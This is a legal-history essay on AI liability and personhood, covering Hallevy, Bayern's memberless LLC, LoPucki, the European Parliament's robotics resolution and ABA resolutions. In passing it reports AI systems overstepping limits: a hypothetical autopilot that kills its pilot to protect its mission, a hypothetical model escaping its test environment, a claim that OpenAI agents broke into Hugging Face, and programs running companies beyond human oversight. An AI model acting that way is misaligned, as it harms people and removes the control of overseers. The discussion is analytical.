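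In the simplest of Hallevy's models, perpetration through another, the machine is an innocent instrument. Someone who programs a robot to burn down a factory is the arsonist, just as someone who persuades a small child to steal is the thief. The next model covers people who did not intend the crime but should have foreseen it as a natural and probable consequence of what they built or used. Hallevy imagined an automatic pilot instructed to protect its mission. When the human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back, the program treats this as a threat and kills the pilot. Its programmers meant no harm, but they could be guilty of a negligence offense if a reasonable programmer would have seen the danger.

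Under Hallevy's direct liability model, the machine itself is guilty. Most crimes require an act and a state of mind. A robot can meet the first requirement by moving its arm. Hallevy defined knowledge as taking in facts through the senses and processing them, which he thought many AI systems already did, and he treated intent as having a goal. He suggested that a computer virus might give a machine a defense resembling intoxication. He also proposed equivalents for the usual punishments: deletion for the death penalty, a period out of use for prison, and community work in place of a fine. He intended the models to be used together, so that convicting the machine would not excuse its makers.

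Hallevy's argument depends on a very weak definition of knowledge, taking in facts and processing them, which a burglar alarm also meets. An owner or a court can already do everything on his list of punishments to a machine without convicting it. If nobody can switch the machine off, no court can carry out the sentence either. The direct model therefore adds little except condemnation, and Solum had already observed that blame makes little sense when the wrongdoer is a program.

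Hallevy's autopilot closely resembles Vladeck's HAL, and both men used loss of control only to ask who should answer for the deaths.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that software could get most of the benefits of personhood without any new law. He developed the argument in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). Bitcoin, a digital currency that needs no bank, had let programs hold money, because whoever has the secret code can spend it. A program might rent storage space, resell it at a profit and pay its own bills, but it could not own a building or sue a customer who cheated it.

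Bayern's solution uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a common form of American business. Its owners are called members, and they write an operating agreement that decides how the company runs. American law gives them great freedom over what to put in it. The procedure has four steps:

1. A person files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement for the company.
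3. The agreement provides that the company will do whatever a particular program decides, within any limits the founder chooses.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The company is still a legal person even though a program makes its decisions, so it can buy a building or sue a customer. The program has no rights and does not need any, just as the director of an ordinary company does not need to own the company's buildings.

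Most of the legal difficulty is in the last step. A model statute adopted by a number of states dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern read this as a default rule that a carefully written agreement could override. If a state insisted on a member, two companies could own each other, with one program directing both. Bayern presented this as a practical way for the law to adapt to autonomous systems, not as a threat. With Thomas Grant, a Cambridge lawyer, and four other co-authors, he later studied how far German, Swiss and British law would allow something similar.

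Scherer, who had proposed a regulatory agency for AI in 2016, disagreed with Bayern in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He doubted that courts would accept Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes and preferred to adapt the law of agency. His doubt is reasonable, since judges tend to resist a reading that uses a rule for winding up empty companies to keep them going forever. But much of Bayern's point holds even if courts reject his reading. A founder could remain the only member and never overrule the program, which would then run a company with a human owner on paper.

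### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted Bayern's main point and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that companies without human controllers would make the threat from AI much worse, and he cited the fears of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates about human-level machines. Few other legal writers of the decade connected an ordinary body of law as directly to advanced AI risk.

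LoPucki expected companies run by programs to have their greatest advantage over human competitors in crime and terrorism. A human criminal fears prison, can be tempted to inform on partners and has to spend time hiding. A program has none of these weaknesses. The company would also give the program an identity, so suppliers and banks would see a registered business with a name and an address and have no reason to suspect that no human was running it.

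He thought governments were badly placed to respond. Programs could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, not just American LLCs. A company that disliked a new rule could quickly move its registration elsewhere. Governments, especially in the United States, did not know who controlled the companies they registered, so they could not identify the ones that programs ran. States and countries also compete for registrations, so a strict one would lose business to a lax one.

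A program clever enough to run a criminal enterprise could also pay a human to sign forms, or use a stolen identity, as criminals do now. A corporate charter would matter most to a system that could make money but not get around ordinary checks on customers, and much less to one that could outwit governments. LoPucki's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about fraud than as one about human extinction. It is still worth acting on, because making companies disclose who really controls them would help against money laundering even if no machine ever ran a company.

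LoPucki also shows why dissolving a rogue company might achieve little. The state can strike the company from the register and seize its assets, but the program that controls it can carry on under another name.

### The European Parliament's draft

European politicians came to the question of legal personhood for machines by considering accidents. The European Parliament cannot propose laws, but it can ask the European Commission, the European Union's executive, to do so. In January 2015 the Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots and AI. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, wrote the resulting draft, which the committee published in May 2016 as *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*.

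The draft opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. Its recitals, which give the reasons for its requests, include an unusually direct account of advanced AI risk. Delvaux wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades" and that, if people did not prepare, this could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

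However, almost nothing the draft requested would have addressed that danger. Delvaux asked for a register of advanced robots, a European agency, a code of ethics for engineers and new liability rules. The closest thing to a safeguard against loss of control was a recommendation for "kill switches" in a model license for designers. Even the research she wanted was to include a way of checking results in the short term.

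### Who changed the recital

Committee members proposed more than 380 amendments that autumn, and the European Parliament published them with their authors' names. Five concern the passage on human survival, but none has a written justification, so their authors' reasons are unknown.

Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, all liberals, wanted to delete the passage on legal personhood. Kallas, who later became prime minister of Estonia, also wanted to remove the reference to Frankenstein. Schaake later chaired a working group for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models, which lists loss of control among the risks developers have to assess.

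Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept the prediction that AI might overtake people within a few decades and cut everything after it. The English translation of his amendment ends mid-phrase, with AI surpassing human capacity "in a manner". Angel Dzhambazki of Bulgaria kept the threat but placed it "at some future point" and made it depend on whether people monitored AI closely. Notis Marias of Greece wrote that AI might surpass humans "to some degree". Another of his amendments mentioned Stephen Hawking's objections, so he was not dismissing the subject.

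Delvaux, the fifth author, kept the warning about control and survival but replaced "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective".

The committee sent its version to the full Parliament in January 2017 as the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dates from February 16. Its recital P mentions only a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". This wording keeps Delvaux's timing and makes Voss's cut, so the committee probably merged the two. The full Parliament held separate roll-call votes on several other recitals but not on this one, which also suggests that members had settled the wording beforehand.

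The change to the recital mattered less in practice than it seems, because recitals are not binding and this one had led to no proposal. The committee also added two requests that concern loss of control. Parliament considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times", and it asked governments to encourage research into long-term risks and opportunities. The final resolution was therefore less alarming than the draft but asked for slightly more. Parliament did not explain how anyone could guarantee control, and the rest of the paragraph containing that demand is about robots replacing people and the emotional attachments people form to them.

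According to Parltrack, a website that collects the Parliament's records, one proposal from other members would have protected the rights of advanced artificial entities, including a right to exist and, for self-aware ones, a right to self-determination. Another would have required that the producer or owner of certain robots be able to shut them down safely at any time. The two proposals were difficult to reconcile because a machine with a right to exist would be harder to shut down lawfully. The Parliament's final list of legal options includes neither.

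### Paragraph 59(f)

In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission to study six possible solutions to the liability problem. The first five deal with compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register. The last, point (f), is a special legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated robots could become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament did not endorse this idea.

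The press focused on this point anyway. *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*, a 2017 article on the robotics site Robohub, called it "a great shame" that most reports had led with personhood and neglected the proposed code of ethics. The reports also missed how far the committee had retreated from Delvaux's version (see table).

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
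|---|---|---|
| AI more capable than humans | Possible within a few decades, and a danger to human control and survival if people do not prepare | Possible in the long term |
| Strict liability | The general rule | One of two approaches for the Commission to evaluate |
| A robot with more autonomy | Less responsibility for the other parties | More responsibility for whoever trained it |
| What a fund could do | Pay victims, and receive investments, donations and the robot's earnings | Pay victims |
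| Electronic persons | Specific rights and obligations | Responsibility for damage, with no mention of rights |
| Who is responsible now | No general statement | A human and not a robot |

The most important change is in the row on autonomy. Delvaux had reasoned that the more a robot decides for itself, the less anyone else should answer for it, which leaves a gap in responsibility that an electronic person could fill. The committee reversed the principle, making the trainer more responsible as the robot becomes more autonomous. This removed most of the reason for electronic personality, but the committee left the proposal in the list. The editing was hasty in places. Point (b) still describes a fund that would "not only" compensate victims, although the committee had deleted the other purpose.

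The resolution also covers less than its references to AI suggest. Parliament's proposed definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", which makes something like Calo's idea of embodiment a legal condition. Software that anyone can copy between computers fits that definition poorly, as does the superhuman AI described in recital P.

Published counts of the final vote differ. The European Parliament's legislative database entry, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats those figures. Press reports gave 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. One of these counts may belong to a different vote, because the minutes, published in Polish as the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list 28 roll-call votes on Delvaux's report that day, and only the last was on the resolution as a whole.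 The only way to settle this is to check the names recorded in that last roll call. The majority was more than 270 on either count.

### The case for a fund that pays victims

The best argument for electronic personality is that it would make it easier for injured people to collect compensation, whether or not robots think. The woman outside the bakery, for example, may not know whether to blame the robot's maker, the software company or the shop. If the robot were an electronic person with its own compensation fund, she could claim against the robot. She would look up its registration number to find the fund and its contributors, and she would have to prove only that the robot had hurt her. The companies could argue later about their shares, and she would collect even if the shop had gone bankrupt.

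Legal personhood for machines resembles some older legal arrangements. A creditor can have a court seize a ship and pay the debt from its value without first finding the owner. Roman owners could let a slave manage a sum of money called a *peculium*, and an owner's liability for the slave's business dealings was often limited to that sum. This protected people who traded with slaves, since they knew there was money to claim, and it encouraged owners to let slaves do business. Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, suggested a digital version of the *peculium* in *The Laws of Robots* (2013).

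If each of the 10,000 delivery robots had its own fund, large enough to cover one injury, the companies would have to set aside $2 billion. If all the robots shared one fund, $8 million would be enough. The shared fund is clearly better, but it is ordinary insurance, so the woman's claim would be against an insurer and not a robot. In a briefing before the vote, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) described such a scheme, with compulsory insurance for robot users and a fund to pay when no policy covered the harm. Neither this scheme nor Abraham and Rabin's fund for automated vehicles required the machine to be a legal person.

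Personhood would help where no insurable owner exists. If Bayern's self-supporting program cheated its customers, they would benefit from being able to sue it and seize its money. But Bayern's method already gives them a company to sue, and a program released without a company is unlikely to register itself and pay into a fund.

Point (c) of the resolution also suggests limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contribute to the fund. Parliament wanted victims of physical injury to keep their full claims, so the limit would apply mainly to property damage. Suppose a faulty update sends the robots into 4,000 parked cars and does $5,000 of damage to each, for a total of $20 million. A fund of $8 million would pay 40 cents on the dollar, and the companies would be judgment-proof by law for the rest, even if they had the money to pay. They would therefore have too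 little incentive to prevent the largest harms.

### Objections to electronic persons

The European Parliament had received advice against legal personality for robots before it voted. Its study *European civil law rules in robotics*, written by the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans about the May 2016 draft, found the idea unhelpful and inappropriate. In April 2018 Nevejans and more than 150 other experts in robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing the idea. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* describes the letter as the first response to the committee's report, although researchers had already published objections.

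The letter's signatories rejected the main argument for electronic persons, that victims would be unable to prove who was liable. They thought the politicians had overestimated even the most advanced robots, partly because of science fiction. They also objected to basing robots' legal status on that of humans, companies or trusts. Human status would give robots rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with human rights. Company status would require humans to represent and direct the robots, and under a trust a human trustee would still be ultimately responsible.

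The point about capability was fair in 2018, but it weakens as the technology improves. The legal points do not depend on how capable the machine is. The comparison with companies is the weakest of these, because Bayern had argued that an American company can continue with no human behind it. The signatories were describing how companies normally work, while LoPucki's article, published the same year, was about what might happen when a company does not work that way.

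Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, had made a more careful case in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) with Grant and Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa. They agreed that a legislature could make robots legal persons, with whatever rights and duties it chose, but asked whether it should. They worried that people could use robots as liability shields, and that robots could violate rights without anyone being able to hold them to account.

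Their example of a shield was the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing large sums to banks and metal traders. The creditors sued the member governments, but the British courts rejected their claims because the council was a separate legal person. Nobody had created it to cheat the creditors, but they still couldn't reach the states' money. A robot with legal personality could protect its maker in the same way. If the shop's robot were the only defendant, the company that chose not to slow it down at doorways could keep its profits, and the woman could recover only what the robot had.

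Bryson, Diamantis and Grant doubted that the law could hold a robot itself to account. Fines and prison deter people, and they deter companies through the people who run them, but a robot has no person inside it to deter.

A supporter of electronic personality could reply that courts sometimes hold a company's owners liable for its debts, and that a legislature could require electronic persons to hold generous funds. This is a good reply for ordinary accidents, but each safeguard makes humans responsible again. Once the safeguards are strong enough, electronic personality adds little to compulsory insurance.

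### The Commission's expert group

The Commission never proposed electronic persons. In 2018 it appointed a group of experts on liability and new technologies, which reported in November 2019 in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. The experts saw no need to give autonomous systems legal personality for the purposes of liability, reasoning that the harm such systems cause is generally traceable to risks that existing persons and companies have taken. Where it is not, they preferred imposing new duties on people to creating a new kind of legal person.

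They also explained why the fund would disappoint. An electronic person would need its own assets to pay claims, which amounts to a cap on liability. Victims would then try to get around the cap by suing the people behind the machine, as creditors do with companies.

The group recommended strict liability for operators of technology that exposes the public to serious risk, such as vehicles and drones in public spaces. It defined the operator as the person who controls the risk and benefits from the technology, which could be the user or a company that keeps the system running remotely. In the bakery case, a court would have to decide whether the shop or the maker had more control over the robot. If the court found the risk serious enough, one of them would pay without proof of fault. The experts also supported compulsory insurance in some situations, and funds for victims of uninsured or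 unidentified machines. They thought systems should keep records of what they do, and that a company that failed to provide those records should bear the burden of proof. These recommendations were close to the first two points of paragraph 59, and to what Vladeck had proposed for the United States.

This is a convincing answer to Parliament's question, but it depends on there being an operator, and "generally" leaves room for exceptions. If a program ran a company with no members, on computers it paid for itself, nobody would clearly fit the definition. The experts could fairly have said that no such case existed in 2019 and that it was better to forbid people to create one. As Pizzetti (2025) notes, EU lawmakers eventually decided to treat even the most sophisticated AI systems as products, and some American states have gone further and banned AI personhood by statute.

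## Bar associations and artificial intelligence, from 2012 to today

The Commission's experts wanted a person or a company to be accountable for every machine. The American Bar Association (ABA) took the same position in 2023. Most of the ABA's earlier work on AI, and most of the state bars' work, was about what lawyers must know and do when they use software in their own practices.

### The duty to keep up with technology

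In August 2012, four months after the first We Robot conference, the ABA's policymaking body, the House of Delegates, amended a comment on Model Rule 1.1, which requires lawyers to be competent. The comment already advised lawyers to keep up with changes in the law and its practice. The House added that this includes keeping up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". A comment only explains a rule, and each state decides whether to adopt the comment.

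*Be competent in AI before adopting, integrating it into your practice* (Tashea and Economou) counted 36 states with such a duty in April 2019. *The ABA Tackles Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Nelson and Simek, 2020) gave the same figure the following January. South Carolina and Michigan had also changed their rules by then, so 38 is probably closer.

The 2012 delegates were thinking mainly of email, online storage and electronic evidence, but their wording also fits AI. A lawyer may fall short of the standard by never learning that a useful program exists, or by using one without learning how it can fail.

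The House also changed the title of Model Rule 5.3 that year, from responsibilities regarding nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance". The rule requires lawyers to supervise people such as paralegals. The ABA's Section of Science & Technology Law later read the new title as covering software as well, but on thin evidence. The commission that proposed the change had explained it as covering nonlawyers outside the firm, and the section otherwise relied on training materials and a student's law review note. Other lawyers nevertheless repeated the section's reading.

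This duty to supervise is the closest legal ethics comes to a rule about controlling a machine. It depends on the lawyer being able to tell when the work is wrong, which gets harder as the software improves. Solum had imagined a human trustee who oversees thousands of trusts run by a program and hardly looks at any of them, and a busy lawyer could end up in the same position.

### State bars before 2020

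The New York State Bar Association adopted its own version of the technology comment in 2015. This version covers only technology that lawyers use to serve clients or handle their confidential information, so it gives New York lawyers no reason to learn about AI in general. In August 2019, the association persuaded the American Bar Association's House of Delegates to encourage websites that sell legal documents to follow a set of best practices, according to the ABA's *Report on the ABA Annual Meeting* (2019).

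In 2016 Florida became the first state to make lawyers study technology. Its supreme court raised lawyers' continuing education requirement from 30 hours every three years to 33, and reserved the extra three for technology.

The State Bar of California appointed a task force in 2018 to study how new technology and new kinds of business could help people who cannot afford a lawyer. The options it published for public feedback in 2019 included letting approved businesses use software to provide services that only lawyers could otherwise offer. Many lawyers objected. California did not adopt the technology comment until 2021.

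All three states were concerned with legal technology. The Minnesota State Bar Association's 2016 seminar in Minneapolis dealt more with AI in general. It was called *Rise of the Machines*, which is also the subtitle of a *Terminator* film, and gave lawyers a lunch-hour introduction to AI and robots, followed by a forecast of how both would change the world.

### The ABA's committee on AI and robotics

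The Section of Science & Technology Law had begun much earlier. Stephen Wu, a Silicon Valley lawyer, helped found its Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Committee in 2007 and chaired the section in 2010 and 2011, according to INBLF's *A Virtual ZOOM and RECORDED Program Schedule* (2020). The committee is older than the We Robot conference. Calo was co-chairing the committee when he served on We Robot's program committee, according to his biography in the University of Miami School of Law's *Speakers & Authors*.

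Wu advises companies that buy and sell technology, and his work for the section was also practical. He chairs its Artificial Intelligence and Robotics National Institute, a two-day course that apparently first met in January 2020 at Santa Clara University. The program in Greenberg Traurig's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics National Institute* (2020) covers contracts, accidents involving driverless cars, privacy, medicine, finance, the workplace and "the ethics of robolawyering". The second institute met online that October, and Crowell & Moring's *Show Me the Money* (2020) lists its session on insurance. Karnow had proposed insuring intelligent programs in 1996, when hardly any existed, and by 2020 lawyers were earning continuing education credit on the subject.

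Wu wrote books on technology law. The section made its most important statements on AI within about two months, in the summer of 2019.

### Advice to NIST

In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that works on technical standards, asked the public what standards AI needed. The ABA's Section of Science & Technology Law replied on June 10 with *Comments of the American Bar Association Section of Science & Technology Law* (2019). The ABA's House of Delegates had not approved the comments, so they were not ABA policy.

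The section wrote about AI in general, with legal practice as its main example. It wanted companies to develop voluntary standards, with the government taking part but not leading. It warned NIST against "front-running" a consensus that industry had not yet reached, and insisted that standards should not slow innovation. Scherer had wanted an agency to write safety standards and certify systems against them, whereas the section wanted governments to impose few mandatory requirements, though it allowed for some on grounds such as public safety.

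Its technical requests were more demanding. AI tools should keep a secure record of their decisions so that a human could later check whether a decision was faulty. They should identify where their training data came from and display their decisions in aggregate, so that people could check whether they treated some groups worse than others. A tool that helps lawyers give advice should always let a human review and correct its work. For physical safety, the section pointed to existing guidance on industrial robots and automated vehicles.

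A secure record would let the lawyer for the woman injured by the delivery robot outside the bakery see what the robot had done, but it would not stop a system that nobody could switch off. The section did not mention loss of control or catastrophic harm. It came closest when it reproduced five principles from a British House of Lords committee, the last of which is that nobody should give AI "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". The section listed this among British and European policies that the United States should match to remain competitive, without commenting on it.

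### Resolution 112

On August 12 the section brought a resolution to the House of Delegates in San Francisco. The draft urged courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues arising from the use of AI, including bias and the difficulty of explaining automated decisions, ethical and beneficial use, and oversight of AI and the companies that sell it. The legal technology blog LawSites reported that the House added "in the practice of law" before approving it as Resolution 112.

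The report that accompanied the resolution shows what the section had in mind. According to Patrick Law Group's *The ABA Speaks on AI*, it went through the duties that lawyers already have. Suppose the maker of the delivery robot hands the injured woman's lawyer 300,000 emails and engineering records. If people read them all at a minute each, for $50 an hour, the review will cost $250,000, which is more than her claim is worth. Software might pick out the 10,000 that are likely to matter, and people could read those for about $8,300. Under the report's approach, the lawyer should:

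- know that such software exists and understand roughly how it works
- discuss with the client whether to use it, and get her consent where appropriate
- consider whether the fee would still be reasonable without it
- find out how the seller will protect her confidential information
- check that the results are accurate.

The section also advised lawyers to avoid "black box" programs that give no reasons for their output, and suggested questions to ask sellers about bias and record-keeping. The "controls and oversight" in the resolution are therefore a law firm's checks on its software and the companies that supply it. Rourk (2020), in *ABA Resolution*, passed the questions on to Dallas lawyers and assured them that fears of AI taking over legal practice were unreasonable.

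This is sensible advice, and the example suggests why it matters beyond law firms. Victims can hold the makers of machines responsible only if they can afford to find the evidence. But judging by published accounts, the report did not deal with loss of control or catastrophic harm either.

The words the House added made less difference than they might seem to, because the draft was also addressed only to courts and lawyers. It would not have applied to AI companies, but it would have covered lawyers who advise them.

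### Why lawyers' duties came first

State bars can discipline lawyers, but they have no power over companies that train dangerous models. Lawyers in many states must also join the bar, which limits how it can spend their dues. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not allow a compulsory bar to spend dues on political causes unless they relate to regulating the profession or improving legal services. If such a bar had campaigned for controls on superintelligence, a member who objected could have sued.

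This does not explain the ABA's choice, because the ABA is voluntary and often speaks about matters far from legal practice. At the same San Francisco meeting, the House urged governments to lead on climate change and to promote a basic income as a human right. The meeting record contains no reason for the words added to Resolution 112.

Part of the explanation is probably that resolutions usually come to the House from the ABA's own sections and committees. The ABA's environmental lawyers proposed the one on climate change, and they had decades of science and legislation to draw on. The section that would naturally have proposed a resolution on advanced AI risk had just advised NIST not to slow the technology down, and the legal literature on loss of control consisted of a few articles.

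The ABA also needed more dues-paying members, as its executive director told the delegates at the meeting. Questions to ask a software company are more useful to most lawyers than a position on human extinction.

Even so, the ABA could have considered advanced AI without leaving the subject of lawyers' duties. Model Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to keep client information secret but lets them reveal it to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". If a lawyer employed by an AI company learned that a model had escaped from its test environment and that the company planned to release it anyway, the lawyer would need to know whether a small chance of a very large disaster counts as reasonably certain harm. The official comment says that a substantial threat of later harm counts, and gives the example of toxic waste in a town's water supply, but "reasonably certain" does not fit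 a risk of perhaps one in a hundred. The section's advice to NIST cited Rule 1.6 only as a reason to protect client data from software suppliers.

Nelson, a past president of the Virginia State Bar, and Simek welcomed Resolution 112 and suggested that the ABA might later recommend legislation. They also recommended Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* to readers, because they feared that its bleak future could become real if lawyers did not deal with AI ethics in time.

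The ABA then formed a working group to write guidelines for lawyers and perhaps a model standard, according to Sensei Enterprises' *Sharon Nelson serving on ABA AI Legal Ethics Working Group* (2020). No model standard had reached the House by early 2023. The House's only resolution on AI in that period, in 2022, dealt with the software that courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend.

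### Resolution 604

On February 6, 2023, ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the House adopted the American Bar Association's *Resolution 604* (2023), the first ABA policy addressed to the companies that make AI. The ABA's Cybersecurity Legal Task Force proposed it, with the Section of Science & Technology Law as a co-sponsor. The House urged companies to keep their AI products "subject to human authority, oversight, and control", to accept responsibility for the harm those products cause, and to document important decisions about design and risk. It also urged Congress, federal agencies and the states to write these principles into law. In *American Bar Association Adopts New AI Accountability Resolution* (2023), the campaign group EPIC considered that last request the most significant part.

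The report justifies the first principle on grounds of legal liability, though the principle might seem to be about loss of control. An algorithm is not a legal person, so if a company could say that the algorithm had decided, nobody would have to answer for the decision. The task force wanted humans in charge so that victims would have someone to sue. Its examples include hiring, loans, bail and driverless cars.

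The report does mention autonomous weapons that can choose targets without a human, in a list of recent innovations. Its appendix lists the congressional investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX among the leading reports on AI, but the task force did not discuss it. In 2018 and 2019, two of these planes crashed after flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts, killing 346 people. The software was simple by the standards of AI, but the pilots had lost control of an automated system, which is what Scherer meant by a loss of local control.

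Under the second principle, companies would not be responsible for harm if they had taken "reasonable measures" against it. This is close to a negligence standard, and it leaves the gap that Vladeck had wanted to close, where a machine injures someone although everybody was careful. According to a footnote, the maker of a sound component should not be liable for defects in a larger product that another company builds around it. That rule works well for brakes but is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which other companies build into thousands of products, because its dangers may appear only in combination with their software.

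The table compares what each of the three statements asked for under the heading of human control.

| Statement | Addressed to | What human control means |
|---|---|---|
| Comments to NIST, June 2019 | A federal agency | People can review the work of legal software and trace faulty decisions afterward |
| Resolution 112, August 2019 | Courts and lawyers | Law firms check their software and its suppliers |
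| Resolution 604, February 2023 | AI companies and lawmakers | Companies stay in charge of their products and answer for them |

By 2023 the ABA had therefore asked for something that would matter if people lost control of an AI system, although it had not considered that danger. The ABA did not explain what a company should do if it could not keep a system under control, or whether the company should release such a system. OpenAI fell short of the first principle in 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but ABA resolutions carry no penalties.

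### The task force and the 2024 ethics opinion

Bar associations soon faced a more urgent problem, as lawyers filed briefs citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over one such brief. Judges and disciplinary authorities have since dealt with many similar cases.

That August the ABA's new president, Mary Smith, created a Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence. Its chair was Lucy Thomson, a former chair of the Section of Science & Technology Law who had worked on Resolution 604. She had discussed the idea with Smith beforehand, according to the ABA Journal's *ABA's AI task force will provide lawyers with practical tips*. PYMNTS's *ABA Forms Task Force to Study Impact of Artificial Intelligence* lists generative AI, access to justice, legal education and the governance of AI through laws and industry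 standards among the task force's subjects. Smith spoke of "the promise and the peril" of new technology, but the ABA Journal's *President's Letter* names bias, cybersecurity and privacy as the risks. The task force described its first annual report, in August 2024, as covering "the Impact of AI on the Practice of Law".

The ABA's ethics committee had issued its first formal opinion on generative AI a month earlier. Formal Opinion 512 applies the existing rules to programs such as ChatGPT:

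- Lawyers must check what a program produces, and how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task.
- Before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its users, they need the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the contract is not enough.
- A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends fifteen minutes instructing a program may charge for those minutes and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the program saved.

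The opinion does not bind any state, but courts have treated the ABA's formal opinions as persuasive, according to the ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs*.

State bars did similar work. California's published practical guidance in November 2023, and Florida's issued an ethics opinion in January 2024. The New York State Bar Association (2024) published an 85-page report from its task force in April. The task force recommended guidelines and training for lawyers. Because the association is voluntary, it was also free to take up broader questions, and the task force wanted it to identify risks that existing law did not cover and to consider how well law works as a way of governing AI.

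### Advanced AI in 2025 and 2026

According to *American Bar Association's AI Task Force concludes work with new report* (So, 2025), the ABA's task force finished its work in December 2025 with a second report, and the ABA's Center for Innovation took over its plans. The section's AI and Robotics National Institute continued. A notice on the events site Meetup announced its seventh edition for October 2025 and invited lawyers to discuss what it should cover.

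In the American Bar Association's *Message from the Chair* (2023), the section's chair wrote of "existential challenges", meaning disruption by technology, cybersecurity and world order, and the sustainability of the planet. AI researchers would take the phrase to mean threats to human survival.

The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026) includes a survey of 84 legal professionals who follow AI closely. One question in effect asked whether artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities at any task, would arrive in 2026. Of the respondents, 65 said no, eight said yes, four were unsure and seven did not answer. More of them, 17, thought that AI would replace entry-level lawyers within five years.

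The editor drew the respondents from a personal network and warned that they were not representative of the profession. They also knew more about AI than most lawyers, so the survey cannot show what the profession as a whole believed. The question about general AI covered a single year, so somebody who expected it in 2027 would have answered no. No question covered whether such a system would be dangerous.

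## What legal thinking had left out by 2020

By 2020 lawyers were preparing for a fairly specific kind of machine. It had a body and a particular job, a known company made it, it hurt people one at a time and by accident, and somebody could switch it off. The general-purpose models that followed fit little of that description, and their makers do not choose all their uses. Each mismatch had been noticed by at least one author, though often in an article about something else.

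### From single-purpose robots to general-purpose models

Suppose a pharmacy's website has an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and it tells a man to take ten times the right dose. A small software company built the assistant with a model it rents from a large developer. The developer has thousands of business customers and designed nothing specifically for pharmacies. The software company knows about pharmacies but cannot inspect the model. The pharmacy sees only the assistant's answers, and its staff may not read them. Each can argue that another was better placed to prevent the mistake, and the man may have to sue all three to find out which is liable.

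The driverless car, the standard case of the decade, raises less of this difficulty because a carmaker knows what its product is for. Calo came closest to the new problem in 2011, when he wrote about "open robots" that owners could program for uses the maker had never imagined. Scherer also saw that developers build AI from parts that strangers wrote. But the maker of an open robot at least knows what the machine can do, while the developer of a general-purpose model may not. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 law review article by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained as a language model and outsiders found could play chess well. The article argues that governments should therefore regulate the technology while companies are still developing it. A witness from IBM had asked Congress to do the opposite and regulate particular uses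 of AI, not the underlying technology.

Lawyers had written about software without a body. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale wrote in 2014 about credit scores and other automated ratings of people, and in 2017 Andrew Tutt proposed an agency for algorithms modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Most of that literature was about decisions institutions make about people, such as refusing a loan. Robot law was mostly about machines that physically injure people. A program that talks to anyone about any subject fits neither very well, although Balkin had warned in 2015 against drawing a sharp line between robots and other AI.

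The gap matters when someone loses only money. Scammers can now imitate the voice of almost anyone they have a recording of. Suppose a mother pays a $10,000 ransom because she thinks she has heard her kidnapped daughter. American product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and she has suffered neither. Judges have also disagreed for decades about whether software is a product at all. Calo had expected courts to become less tolerant of software makers once software could injure people, but he was thinking of injuries caused by robots.

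### Misuse and loss of control

Because the kidnapper in this example is a stranger to the company that made the voice program, a court might treat the crime as a superseding cause and excuse the company. Most writers on AI liability focused on accidents and gave crime little attention. Calo worried about people who might use AI to attack society, but he raised this in a policy essay and did not work out who would be liable.

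The fullest early treatment came from outside the law reviews. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report, described how AI could help hackers, propagandists and terrorists. Its 26 authors included Bryson and Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who had written about autonomous weapons. A year later OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, partly for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. Anyone following the field could therefore have known about general-purpose models and the risk of their misuse before the decade ended.

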